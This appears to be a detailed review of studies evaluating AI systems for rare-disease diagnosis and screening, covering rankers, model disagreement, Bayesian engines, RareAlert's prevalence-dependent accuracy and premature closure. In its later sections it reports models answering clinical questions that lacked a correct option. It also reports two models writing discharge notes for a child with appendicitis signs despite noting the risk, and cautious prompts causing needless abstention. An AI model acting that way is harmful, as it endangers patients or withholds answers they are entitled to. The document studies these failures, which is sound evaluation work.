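Clinicians already use Exomiser to rank genes, normally with a patient's genetic data. Jiang and colleagues gave it phenotype terms alone, so their results are weak evidence of how well the full program performs. They counted an answer as right if the gene responsible came first.

| Ranker | All ultra-rare cases | Tenth with the highest top score | Tenth with the widest margin |
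|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, phenotype terms only | 13.3% | 0–4.3%, depending on ties | 29.0% |
| Ranker of Jiang and colleagues | about 25% | 45.8% | 81.0% |

Exomiser's top score gave no usable threshold, because 228 of the 939 cases tied at the cut-off. Exomiser also reports a p-value for each candidate, but in the tenth of cases with the best p-values, only 7.5% of answers were right, a lower rate than across all cases. Selecting cases by the margin more than doubled the accuracy, but about seven in ten of the selected answers were still wrong. The margin could therefore help a specialist decide which cases to read first, but could not justify acting on an answer without review.

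The margin worked much better for the researchers' own ranker, although the 81.0% falls to 64.6% when averaged over diseases. The result depended heavily on which score they subtracted. Subtracting the average score of all 8,553 diseases also removes any part the scores share, but it raised accuracy in the most confident tenth only from 45.8% to 47.9%. Subtracting the score of the tenth-ranked candidate raised it to 74.1%. The useful comparison is therefore with the few strongest competing diseases.

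Jiang and colleagues checked whether the cases with the widest margins were simply easy by looking at how language models did on them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning on was right in 44.0% of these cases, compared with 22.4% of all ultra-rare cases, so they were somewhat easier. But the ranker was right in 83.3% of the same cases. These patients also didn't typically have one giveaway symptom. They had 15 recorded findings on average, compared with 9 for the rest, and their strongest finding supplied a smaller share of the evidence.

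The 81.0% accuracy depends on the milder leakage control. Under the strictest control, accuracy falls to 12.3%, compared with 5.2% for all ultra-rare cases. Selecting cases by margin still more than doubled accuracy, so there is better evidence that the margin can sort cases than there is for any particular accuracy figure. Results on the RareBench cohorts favour the milder control, but they measure the ranker's overall accuracy, not how well its margin sorts cases.

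Poor notes also make the margin less reliable. Accuracy in the tenth of cases with the widest margin fell from 82.8% to 62.4% when the most distinctive 30% of findings were deleted, and to 39.8% when half were deleted. In the tenth of cases where DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning off stated the highest confidence, its accuracy on the same shortened records was 21.5% and 12.9%, respectively. The ranker's margin may therefore still be the better signal at triage, but patients with only one or two recorded findings never had a wide enough margin to qualify.

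### When the right disease is not on the list

The first candidate can lead the second by a wide margin and still fit the patient poorly. If the right disease is missing from the database, every score may be low, but the margin doesn't reflect this because that low level is part of *b*, which the subtraction removes.

Jiang and colleagues could not test this on their patients, because the right disease was always in the database. They instead used a program that searches 5,183 scientific abstracts for one relevant to a given claim. They deleted a random quarter of the abstracts, which left some of the 300 claims with no relevant abstract. The margin was better than the top score for judging whether the program's first choice was right (AUROC 0.83 versus 0.75), but worse for judging whether any relevant abstract remained (0.68 versus 0.72).

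A hospital that wants to detect missing diseases therefore needs a separate signal, and the top score is not always a good one. In another test of matching disease names to a catalogue, one program's top score reached only 0.66 at detecting missing entries. Correcting it for how distinctive the words in each query were raised this to 0.77. A phenotype ranker might need a similar correction for the length of the patient's record, but the study did not test that.

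The margin will also be narrow if the first two candidates are subtypes of one disease, even when the ranker has found the right disease. Testers can merge such entries before calculating the margin, as long as the decision doesn't depend on the subtype.

### Scores alone cannot show which signal to use

It would be convenient to choose between the top score and the margin by looking at a ranker's scores on past patients, without finding out who had which disease. Jiang and colleagues prove that this can't work in general. Their argument amounts to comparing two imaginary hospitals:

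1. In both hospitals, the top score and the margin vary independently of each other, and the scores have exactly the same distribution.
2. In hospital A, the ranker is right whenever the margin is above its median and wrong otherwise. In hospital B, it is right whenever the top score is above its median and wrong otherwise.
3. The ranker is therefore right for half the patients in each hospital.
4. If both hospitals accept the half of answers with the widest margins, hospital A gets 100% accuracy and hospital B gets 50%. If they use the top score, the results are reversed.

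Nothing in the scores distinguishes hospital A from hospital B, so each needs cases with known diagnoses to choose its signal.

Whether the margin between the first two candidates outperforms the top score can also depend on the score's units. LIRICAL, another phenotype ranker, reports each candidate's score as both a likelihood ratio and a probability, and the ranking is the same either way. With likelihood ratios, the margin's AUROC was 0.056 higher than the top score's. With probabilities, it was 0.281 lower. The top probability was at its maximum in 80% of cases, and in 28% the first two candidates' probabilities did not measurably differ. A hospital should therefore test the margin using scores that have not been converted to probabilities.

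### Comparing a language model with a ranker

A ranker can also check a language model's answer. On ultra-rare diseases, agreement between the two predicted whether the language model was right, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.92 for four small models and 0.76 for two versions of DeepSeek-V4. If a hospital already uses a language model for diagnosis, a disagreement with the ranker is a good reason to have someone review the case. Some disagreements will be false alarms caused by unrecognised synonyms.

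Disagreement between the two systems doesn't show which one is right. Jiang and colleagues trained a program to choose between the ranker's answer and the language model's, using the confidence of both. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a program that picked the correct answer whenever either system gave it would have been right in 39.2% of ultra-rare cases. The trained program was right in 25.7%, and the ranker alone in 25.4%. With the small models, the program learned to always choose the ranker's answer.

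### Disagreement between language models

Language models differ widely in their diagnoses of rare diseases. In the diagnostic part of *RareLens* (July 2026), Chen and colleagues had eleven models each name five diagnoses from the information available at a first visit. Together, the models named an average of 26.7 different diseases per patient, out of a possible 55.

The average overlap between two models' lists was 0.18, measured as the number of shared diagnoses divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both lists. Two lists of five have an overlap of 0.11 (1/9) if they share one diagnosis and 0.25 (2/8) if they share two, so a typical pair of models shared only one or two of their five diagnoses.

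Flagging every case where two lists differ would therefore flag nearly every rare-disease patient. It might be more useful to count how many different diseases the models rank first, and to warn when that count passes a threshold set on labelled cases. Those cases should include patients with common diseases, whom this diagnostic test left out. Disagreement is common, but the overlap figures don't measure how well it predicts an error.

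Combining the models' lists gives better evidence that their disagreement contains useful information. Chen and colleagues trained a program to reorder the candidate diseases according to how many models named each one, how high they ranked it and how confident they were. The program ranked the right disease first in 65.5% of 8,567 test cases, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5, the best single model. It also beat majority voting and the other simple rules they tried.

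The combined system was right in 26% to 51% of the cases that each model got wrong, depending on the model. These "rescue" rates leave out cases that the model got right and the combined system got wrong. GPT-5 was wrong in 42.9% of cases, so rescuing at least 26% of those would add about 11 percentage points or more to its accuracy. The actual improvement was 8.4 points, so GPT-5 must have been right and the combined system wrong in roughly 3% of all cases, or more.

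When at least ten of the eleven models were wrong, the combined system was right in only 15.3% of cases. Asking more models helps when some already have the right answer, but much less with diseases that nearly all of them miss. The diagnosis step took 2.8 minutes on average, which may be too slow for rating urgency at an emergency desk but is fast enough for a referral.

### When models share an error

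Two models that agree may both be wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens when two models judge whether a claim is true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The formula also applies to a yes-or-no triage decision, such as whether to investigate a rare disease. Suppose two models each miss 30% of the patients who need investigation. If their errors were independent, both models would miss the same 9% of these patients. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would miss the same 17% or so, and comparing the models' answers would not flag those patients.

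Gorbett and colleagues measured errors in 15 open-weight models on general rather than medical claims. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. They also used two kinds of probe to read the models' internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose slightly. In the triage example, the lower correlation would still leave both models missing about 14% of the patients. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different company.

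The errors of accurate models are not independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they were more accurate or came from the same developer. Two related Llama models did so on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 33% expected by chance.

Majority voting is less useful when models make the same mistakes. In the legal benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

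These results come from multiple-choice questions and true-or-false claims, so they don't show how often models name the same wrong disease. But two models that learned from similar text may well both answer "allergic reaction" for the woman with the tight throat. A phenotype ranker should be less prone to that mistake, though it depends on the same notes. Disagreement between systems is therefore a good reason to review a case, but agreement doesn't justify skipping the review.

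### Moving the probabilities to a Bayesian engine

Another approach is to have a separate program, rather than the language model, estimate the probabilities. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, released in April, that uses a language model only to question the patient and turn the replies into structured findings. A Bayesian engine then calculates the probability of each disease from a table of how common the diseases are and how often each disease causes each finding. It gives a diagnosis if one disease's probability passes a set threshold, and abstains if none does before the questions run out.

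The calculation multiplies the starting odds by a ratio for each finding. Suppose that, among patients with swollen lips, allergic reactions are 99 times as common as hereditary angioedema, and that the findings are distributed as follows:

| Finding | With hereditary angioedema | With an allergic reaction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hives | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Antihistamine did not help | 90% | 30% | 3 |
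| Bouts of stomach pain since childhood | 80% | 4% | 20 |

For the woman with the tight throat, the odds of hereditary angioedema are 1/99 × 9 × 3 × 20 = 5.45, a probability of about 85%. A clinician can see how much each finding contributed and correct any number that looks wrong. MoBayes gives a finding less weight if the patient sounded unsure about it.

The engine treats findings as independent once the disease is known. If two findings usually occur together, it counts some of the evidence twice, which can make its probabilities too extreme. This may have happened when Kesmen and colleagues tested six language models as the interface on 50 simulated patients. When the engine gave a disease at least 95% probability, it was right in 97% of cases with one model but only 83% to 90% with the other five. Each figure is based on about 25 to 32 patients, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests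 that an explicit calculation needs a calibration check too.

The patients came from DDXPlus, which covers 49 diseases. The table compares MoBayes, using the small model GPT-5.4-nano, with the larger GPT-5.4 alone. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Diseases, by how common they are in the dataset | Patients | MoBayes right | GPT-5.4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common 16 | 20 | 18 (90%) | 11 (55%) |
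| Middle 17 | 17 | 12 (71%) | 12 (71%) |
| Least common 16 | 13 | 9 (69%) | 7 (54%) |

Kesmen and colleagues use "rare" for the last group, which is the least common third of the 49 diseases and does not meet a legal definition of rarity. MoBayes led by two patients in that group, and most of its overall advantage came from the common diseases.

The starting probabilities may matter more for uncommon diseases. In a separate run, the researchers gave all 49 diseases equal starting probabilities instead of using their true frequencies. Accuracy rose from 62% to 77% in the least common group and fell from 76% to 65% in the middle group, while overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Each group's change amounts to two patients.

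MoBayes also had an advantage in this comparison because its table came from about a million training records in the same synthetic dataset as the test patients, while GPT-5.4 had to name diseases from memory. When GPT-5.4 supplied the table for a different set of 18 diseases, MoBayes was right in 70% of cases and GPT-5.4 alone in 72%. GPT-5.4-nano alone was right in only 52%, so MoBayes seems to help a small model a good deal. Much of its lead over GPT-5.4, however, probably came from better data.

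The engine can still reach a wrong diagnosis when the language model gives it incorrect findings. Across the six interface models, MoBayes made 83 wrong diagnoses, and in 41 of them the system had recorded at least three findings that the patient did not have.

For ultra-rare diseases, the main obstacle is getting them into the engine's table. The engine can diagnose only the diseases in the table, so it will either misdiagnose a patient with any other disease or abstain. Adding a disease requires an estimate of how often it causes each finding, and a handful of case reports isn't enough for a reliable estimate. A hospital could use a language model to fill the gaps, as Kesmen and colleagues did for the 18 diseases, but the table would then contain that model's mistakes about the diseases on which it is least reliable.

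## Screening all patients for possible rare disease

Most of the systems described so far diagnose patients who already have a rare disease. A clinic could also use a program to screen every patient at the first visit for a possible rare disease. Chen and colleagues built RareAlert to do this. It gives each patient a risk score but does not name a disease.

### Ten models, then one

Chen and colleagues built the system in four steps:

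1. Ten language models each read the patient's age, sex, history and examination findings from the first visit. Each gives a risk score from 0 (no risk of a rare disease) to 100 (certainty), lists the findings that influenced it most, and explains its reasoning.
2. A conventional machine-learning program takes the ten scores and learns, from cases with known diagnoses, to predict which patients have a rare disease. Its predicted probability, multiplied by 100, becomes the reference score.
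3. A single open-weight model learns to produce the reference score and an explanation directly from the first-visit text.
4. That model then works alone, with a score of 70 as the cut-off for flagging a patient.

A hospital needs only the final model, which it can run on its own computers without sending records elsewhere. Of the ten original models, GPT-4.1 had the largest influence on the combined score in 87% of cases, according to *RareAlert*, the January 2026 paper on the system.

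In July, Chen and colleagues reported a test of RareAlert on 31,505 cases that they had kept out of training. It flagged 77.8% of the patients with a rare disease (sensitivity) and left 93.5% of the others unflagged (specificity). Of the flagged patients, 81.8% had a rare disease (positive predictive value). The table compares how well different systems rank patients with a rare disease above the rest.

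| System | AUROC |
|---|---|
| RareAlert | 0.917 |
| Plain average of 16 models' raw scores | 0.913 |
| GPT-5 | 0.905 |
| o3-mini | 0.897 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.896 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.882 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.859 |

RareAlert ranked patients best, but a plain average did almost as well. RareAlert's main benefit is therefore practical, because it runs as one local model instead of many. GPT-5 also came close without special training. The comparison includes no models from late 2026.

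The final model is Qwen3-4B in the January paper and Qwen3-32B, which is eight times as large, in the July paper. A hospital could run the smaller one on much cheaper hardware. The share of rare-disease cases in the dataset also rose from 24% to 27%, yet both papers report the same sensitivity, specificity and predictive values to three decimal places. With 24% rare cases, that sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 79%, so the published figures fit only the July data. Both papers also report 0.668 for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives and negatives into one score, but their other results imply about 0.72. These discrepancies may be clerical, but a hospital considering RareAlert should ask for the underlying counts and find out which model produced them.

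### Raw scores that are far too high

The ten models' raw scores were badly miscalibrated. *RareAlert* reports the most common score ranges:

| Patients | Most common range | Second most common range |
|---|---|---|
| With a rare disease | 85–90 (34.7%) | 75–80 (26.0%) |
| Without a rare disease | 75–80 (26.0%) | 65–70 (25.2%) |

A score of 75 to 80 was equally common in cases with and without a rare disease, so it did not help distinguish them. About 24% of the cases with that score involved a rare disease, the same share as in the whole dataset. In a clinic where 1% of patients have a rare disease, a patient with that score would have about a 1% chance of having one.

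The average raw score was also too high. It was at least 39, even counting every score outside the ranges in the table as zero, whereas calibrated scores would have averaged 24. The models overestimated the risk of a rare disease here, although they often favour common diseases when they name a diagnosis. The prompt may be partly responsible, because a model may treat a question about rare disease as a hint.

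The second step should correct the scores, because the program learns from known diagnoses, and Chen and colleagues describe the result as calibrated. Their cut-off of 70 gives some reason to doubt this. They chose it with the Youden index, which finds the score where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. That score is equally common among patients with and without a rare disease, so it should correspond to the average risk in the dataset, about 27%. If the scores were calibrated, the cut-off would therefore be about 27. A cut-off of 70 suggests that a RareAlert score of 70 means a risk closer to 27% than to 70%, unless very few patients scored between 27 and 70.

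### From 27% to 1%

The positive predictive value depends on how many of the screened patients have a rare disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The published 82% depends on the share of cases in the July dataset that had a rare disease, which was about 27%. The share in an ordinary clinic is much lower. Rare diseases are usually estimated to affect 3.5% to 5.9% of the whole population, and many of these people don't need screening because they already have a diagnosis. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 patients if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

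| Prevalence | Found | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.2%, as in the dataset | 2,116 | 604 | 473 | 82% |
| 5% | 389 | 111 | 618 | 39% |
| 1% | 78 | 22 | 644 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 649 | 1% |

At 1% prevalence, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day would get about two alerts a day, and roughly one a week would be right.

Researchers have a standard correction for samples with too many patients with the disease. The *OPCRD ADEPT application Study Protocol* (2022) applies it to MendelScan, a British tool that searches general practitioners' coded records for patterns typical of particular rare diseases. The study compares each patient with a rare disease to 100 others from the same practice, then adjusts the positive predictive value for the fraction of other patients sampled. Anyone who quotes RareAlert's 82% should make a similar adjustment for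 the clinic in question.

At an 11% chance of a rare disease, referring a flagged patient is justified if missing the disease is more than about eight times as bad as a needless referral. The case for follow-up is stronger when the next step is quick. Spending five minutes on each of the 722 flagged patients' records would take a doctor about 60 hours, or 46 minutes for each of the 78 patients with a rare disease. Sending all 722 for genetic testing would be much harder to defend.

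The cut-off also needs to change with prevalence. The Youden index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. But among 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence, a point of sensitivity represents one patient with the disease, while a point of specificity represents 99 patients without it. Specificity would have to reach about 99.2%, with no loss of sensitivity, for half of the alerts to be correct. A higher cut-off would raise specificity but miss more patients with the disease.

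Specificity may be lower on new cases. In their physician study, Chen and colleagues ran RareAlert on 371 rare and 916 other cases from outside the dataset. Sensitivity was 78.4%, about the same as before. But overall accuracy at the screening stage was at most 82.9% in every arm, which means specificity was at most about 85%. At that specificity, screening 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence would produce about 1,500 false alarms, and only 5% of alerts would be right. Specificity could be higher among ordinary primary-care patients, because many have minor complaints and could be easier to clear than these cases.

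MendelScan makes the opposite compromise, raising few false alarms but missing most patients. It uses fixed rules, not a language model, and each rule screens for one disease. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* tested the rules for 34 diseases. Median specificity was 99.9966%, or about three false alarms per 100,000 people without the disease. Median sensitivity was 3.8%, so a typical rule missed about 96% of patients with the disease.

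### Journal cases and hospital cases

RareAlert's results may partly reflect an ability to distinguish published case reports from hospital records. Chen and colleagues collected 267,369 published case reports by searching PubMed for each disease in the Orphanet database. They took another 161,734 cases from MIMIC-IV, which holds the records of a single American hospital. Quality checks reduced the total to 157,525. The PubMed search targeted rare diseases, so most of the rare cases probably came from journals. Most of the hospital cases probably involved common diseases.

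How much this matters depends on how many of the non-rare cases also came from journals. If 90% of the rare cases and 10% of the others did, a program that labelled only the journal cases "rare", without using any medical information, would have 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity and an AUROC of 0.90, close to RareAlert's 0.917. If half of the non-rare cases came from journals instead of 10%, the program's AUROC would be only 0.70. Interpreting RareAlert's AUROC therefore requires the number of rare and non-rare cases from each source.

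A model could plausibly tell the sources apart, because case reports focus on what makes a patient interesting, while hospital notes cover whatever happened during the stay. MIMIC-IV also includes only adults, so any child in the dataset must come from a journal. Chen and colleagues used a language model to put every case into the same structure, which probably made the writing style more uniform but could not remove these differences in content.

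This problem is called confounding by provenance. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) warns that a model trained on notes from several institutions can learn to associate signs of the source with the label, then fail on data where source and label are related differently. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) describes an extreme case in biological images, where each of 16 genetic labels came from only one of eight studies. Knowing the study was enough to predict most labels, so the paper uses prediction from the source alone, rather than chance, as the baseline for its image classifier.

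RareAlert may have learned such cues in training. Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.809 in the January paper before any special training, and the July version of RareAlert, built on the same model, reached 0.917. The gain may come partly from better medical judgement and partly from familiarity with the dataset. Even without special training, a model could score higher because of the source if it has learned that polished case histories tend to end in unusual diagnoses.

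Three checks would help to separate these explanations:

- Testers can calculate AUROC separately for journal cases and hospital cases. If it falls well below 0.917 in both groups, the source was probably helping.
- They can train a simple program to identify the source from the text, then measure how well its output separates rare from non-rare cases.
- They can change how strongly source and label are linked between the training and test data, and see whether accuracy falls. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) provides software for this.

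The labels can also be wrong, because a case counts as rare only if the final diagnosis in the record is a rare disease. If hospital staff never recognised a patient's rare disease, the case counts as non-rare and flagging it counts as a false alarm, even though RareAlert is meant to find such patients.

### What a prospective trial would have to measure

A prospective trial would avoid the problem of mixed sources. Researchers would run RareAlert on consecutive patients, using the notes as staff wrote them, and store each score before anyone knew the diagnosis. They would need to measure several things:

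- **Missed cases.** Following only the flagged patients would reveal false alarms but not missed diseases. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 500 unflagged patients would contain about one missed case, so researchers would need later records for everyone.
- **Alarms that only look false.** Diagnosis can take years, so many correctly flagged patients could still be undiagnosed when a trial ended.
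- **Effects on care.** Clinics with and without the alerts should be compared on time to diagnosis, extra tests, referrals and harm from false alarms. Random assignment of clinics would make the comparison more reliable.
- **Differences between groups.** Sensitivity and calibration could be much worse for ultra-rare diseases, or for some groups of patients, than the averages suggest.

The *OPCRD ADEPT application Study Protocol* corrects the false-alarm count for patients who have the disease but have not been diagnosed. Suppose that, based on prevalence, 100 patients in some population are expected to have a disease, and 60 have a diagnosis. The other 40 are presumably undiagnosed. If the tool's sensitivity is 78%, it should flag about 31 of them, so about 31 apparent false alarms should count as correct. This assumes that the tool finds undiagnosed patients as easily as diagnosed ones,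 which may be too optimistic, since undiagnosed patients may have less typical symptoms.

The trial would also have to be large. Estimating a sensitivity of 78% to within five percentage points takes about 265 patients with a rare disease. At 1% prevalence, that means screening about 26,500 people. Separate results for ultra-rare diseases would require far more.

### Studies under way

No prospective trial of RareAlert appears to have begun by early December 2026. A trial listed by Syfrah covers 13 sites, including Peking Union Medical College Hospital, but its participants are physicians diagnosing stored cases. Veeva's *artificial intelligence for rare disease diagnosis* describes what seems to be the same trial, with 150 physicians planned and an expert panel that judges the diagnoses without knowing who had AI assistance. That design can show whether AI helps doctors diagnose a case,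 but not how many false alarms it would cause if used to screen all patients. According to Sixth Tone, the team behind the diagnostic system DeepRare plans to validate it on 20,000 more rare-disease cases, which won't measure false alarms either.

Some general practices have already tried rule-based screening. *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool* describes a pilot that ran from January 2019 to October 2020 in a group of British general practices with 68,705 patients. MendelScan searched their records using rules for 76 diseases, and reviewers read the flagged records before sending reports to the patients' doctors. The Health Research Authority's *The MendelScan study v1* summarises a later study of whether such searches are acceptable in primary care. A first trial of RareAlert could use the same review step, which would stop many false alarms before they reached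 a patient.

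## Getting the model to ask questions or abstain

The thresholds and checks described so far apply after the model has answered. It may be better for the model to ask for a missing finding or abstain instead of answering. Most models seldom do either unprompted, and the methods that make them do so more often can also make them ask or abstain needlessly.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

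Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before there is enough evidence. A language model may do this because it is too confident in its diagnosis, or because it answers when it should ask, abstain or escalate. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that a model can have one fault without the other. It may state low confidence and still answer because it is biased towards responding.

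Suppose one system writes "allergic reaction, 40%; treat as allergy" for the woman with the tight throat. Its confidence may be reasonable, but the recommendation is premature. Another system puts an allergic reaction at 95%, which is too high, but first asks whether she has had similar attacks before, and her reply may correct the estimate. Better calibration would not stop the first system from answering at 40% unless the hospital also set a threshold below which it may not answer. In the exam experiment by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, GPT-5 also tended to answer when its confidence had fallen, usually picking a wrong option.

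### Questions with no right answer

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, Stanford, May 2026) measured how often five models answer when they shouldn't. The study used 500 questions in the style of the US licensing exam (MedQA) and 490 from African medical schools (AfriMed-QA), and removed the correct option from half of each set. The prompt didn't indicate which questions had changed, but it always allowed the models to abstain.

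A second version of the prompt added a safety rule requiring the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The rule included the statement "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess."

The researchers also used two sets of open-ended questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. One set had 861 ordinary questions, and the other had 191 adversarial questions that physicians had designed to draw out unsafe answers. For both sets, the safety rule told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty if it lacked information. The table shows how often each model answered inappropriately, first without the safety rule and then with it.

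| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, correct option removed | 81% → 65% | 78% → 53% | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% |
| AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | 82% → 66% | 74% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% |
| HealthBench, ordinary | 25% → 19% | 45% → 38% | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% |
| HealthBench, adversarial | 59% → 51% | 91% → 82% | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% |

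The safety rule helped every model on every test, but many errors remained. When none of the options on an exam question was right, the models still chose one nearly half the time.

The rates for ordinary HealthBench questions look low partly because 250 of the 861 questions contained enough information for a direct answer. Excluding them raises the average without the safety rule from 30% to about 42%. The models did worst on questions that lacked important details but showed no sign of danger, answering 73% to 96% of them without asking for more. When the missing details might have pointed to an emergency, the rate was only 5% to 36%. This is worrying because rare diseases often begin with complaints that seem harmless. Years earlier, the woman might have sent a message about stomach pain every few weeks, which is the kind of message that models answer too readily.

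One adversarial question described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 mentioned the risk but wrote the notes anyway.

Language models also judged the open-ended answers. The main results use the judgments of GPT-5.4, which was one of the models tested. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly agreed. The exam results don't depend on a judge.

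### The cost in needless refusals

The safety rule did little harm to most models' performance on answerable questions. On exam questions that still had a correct option, accuracy fell by an average of one percentage point for four of the models. It fell further for Grok 3, which had improved the most on the unanswerable questions. On HealthBench questions with enough information, the models asked for clarification or escalated in 3.5% of cases, both with and without the rule. Handler and colleagues measured needless abstention on the exam questions but did not publish the rates, so the fall in accuracy is the best available indication of how often it happened.

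Whether that loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how many cases lack enough information. Half of the exam questions had no right answer, which is probably a far higher share than in a clinic. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 triage notes contain too little to support a conclusion. Reducing the rate of inappropriate answers on those notes from 70% to 48% would prevent 22 such answers. If accuracy on the other 900 notes fell by one point, the system would lose 9 right answers, and if it fell by five points, 45.

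*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,048 real psychiatric notes from a Romanian hospital. The notes were divided into stages, and psychiatrists marked the point at which each note supported a diagnosis. Even when the prompt allowed abstention, most of the models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases in which the psychiatrists considered the evidence insufficient. Prompts that encouraged caution reduced premature diagnoses but made the models abstain too often when the evidence was sufficient. In about 10% of cases, the psychiatrists disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient, so some of these errors are debatable.

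General instructions to be careful also don't reliably produce questions. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested 11 models on reconstructed patient messages that reveal information in stages. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases that required it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models did not become more cautious as the histories became sparser. Ren and colleagues, however, found that average confidence rose with the amount of information. Because these findings differ, a hospital should check how the model it plans to use responds to missing information.

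### One question, two explanations

A question is useful if its likely answer differs between the competing diagnoses. In the invented Bayesian example, the woman with the tight throat would have a 21% chance of hereditary angioedema based only on her lack of hives and the failed antihistamine.

The system now asks the patient whether she has had bouts of stomach pain since childhood, which are much more common with hereditary angioedema. The probability that she has the disease rises to 85% if she says yes and falls to 5% if she says no. She needs emergency care either way, so the question must not delay it, but her answer could change which drug she receives.

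A program can choose such questions by their expected information gain:

gain = *H*(now) − Σ P(answer) × *H*(after that answer)

*H* is the entropy of the probabilities, and the sum runs over the possible answers. In the woman's case, the entropy is 0.52 before the question. It would be 0.43 after a yes, which has a 20% chance, and 0.21 after a no. The expected entropy after the question is 0.25, so the gain is about 0.27. A question that patients with either disease would answer the same way has a gain of zero.

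*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle. It also treats closely related diagnoses as partly the same, so it doesn't waste questions distinguishing two kinds of pneumonia. On 469 cases with most clinical details hidden, it was right 26.9 percentage points more often than the same model answering immediately. Most of this gain came from asking questions at all, since a version that chose them without the calculation was only 5.7 points behind. But when only the imaging results were missing, questions chosen without the calculation added about one point, while MedClarify's added almost 24. A language model played the patient, and the cases weren't chosen for rare diseases.

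### Asking about rare diseases

Calculating the gain requires a list of candidate diagnoses. If the list for the woman contains only an allergic reaction, drug-induced swelling and an insect sting, the best question may be whether something stung her, and the system might never ask about stomach pain.

*HPOQuest* (Zaripova, Navab and colleagues, 2026) tested question-asking on four public groups of rare-disease patients from the 2024 RareBench. Its system started with three phenotype terms per patient and could ask about 20 more, with answers taken from the patient's record. The table compares it with DeepRare, which ran on the same small language model and started with the same three terms but asked no questions. The bottom row is calculated from the others.

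| Patients | Number | Right disease first: DeepRare → HPOQuest | Right disease in top five: DeepRare → HPOQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (ultra-rare diseases) | 40 | 5.0% → 35.0% | 5.0% → 50.0% |
| HMS (inflammatory diseases) | 88 | 12.5% → 15.9% | 22.7% → 25.0% |
| LIRICAL (published case reports) | 370 | 28.6% → 28.6% | 39.2% → 45.1% |
| RAMEDIS (metabolic diseases) | 624 | 33.2% → 27.6% | 48.9% → 49.0% |
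| All | 1,122 | 29% → 27% | 42% → 46% |

The paper emphasises the 30-point gain on the MME group, but that group had only 12 patients. Across all patients, the questions helped get the right disease onto the list but not to the top of it. The starting terms were also unusually informative, because two of the three were the patient's rarest findings. At about six minutes per patient, the system is too slow for an emergency desk.

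*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) reports a clearer failure. In its test, the system could propose one finding to check for each of 503 rare-disease patients, after two of the patient's findings had been hidden from it. The system proposed a hidden finding in 0.6% of trials, compared with 1.2% for a finding picked at random from the profile of the leading disease. A perfect choice would have put the right disease first for another 11% of patients. In one case, asking about a raised blood marker moved a rare metabolic disease from sixth place to first.

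The system failed mainly because it asked about findings that separate the textbook profiles of the candidate diseases, but only 37% of the patients' recorded findings appeared in the profile of their own disease. The measured success rate also depends heavily on how the simulated patient answers. If it had answered yes whenever the profile of the right disease contained the finding, 17.3% of the questions would have seemed successful.

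The same system's review step was more useful. After ranking the diseases, the language model reviewed the evidence for the first one and confirmed it, flagged it as doubtful or rejected it. Confirmed answers were right 51.4% of the time, flagged ones 15.5% and rejected ones 12.1%. Withholding every unconfirmed answer would have raised the system's accuracy from 36% to 51%, but it would also have removed about one in six of its right answers. These figures count a closely related disease as correct.

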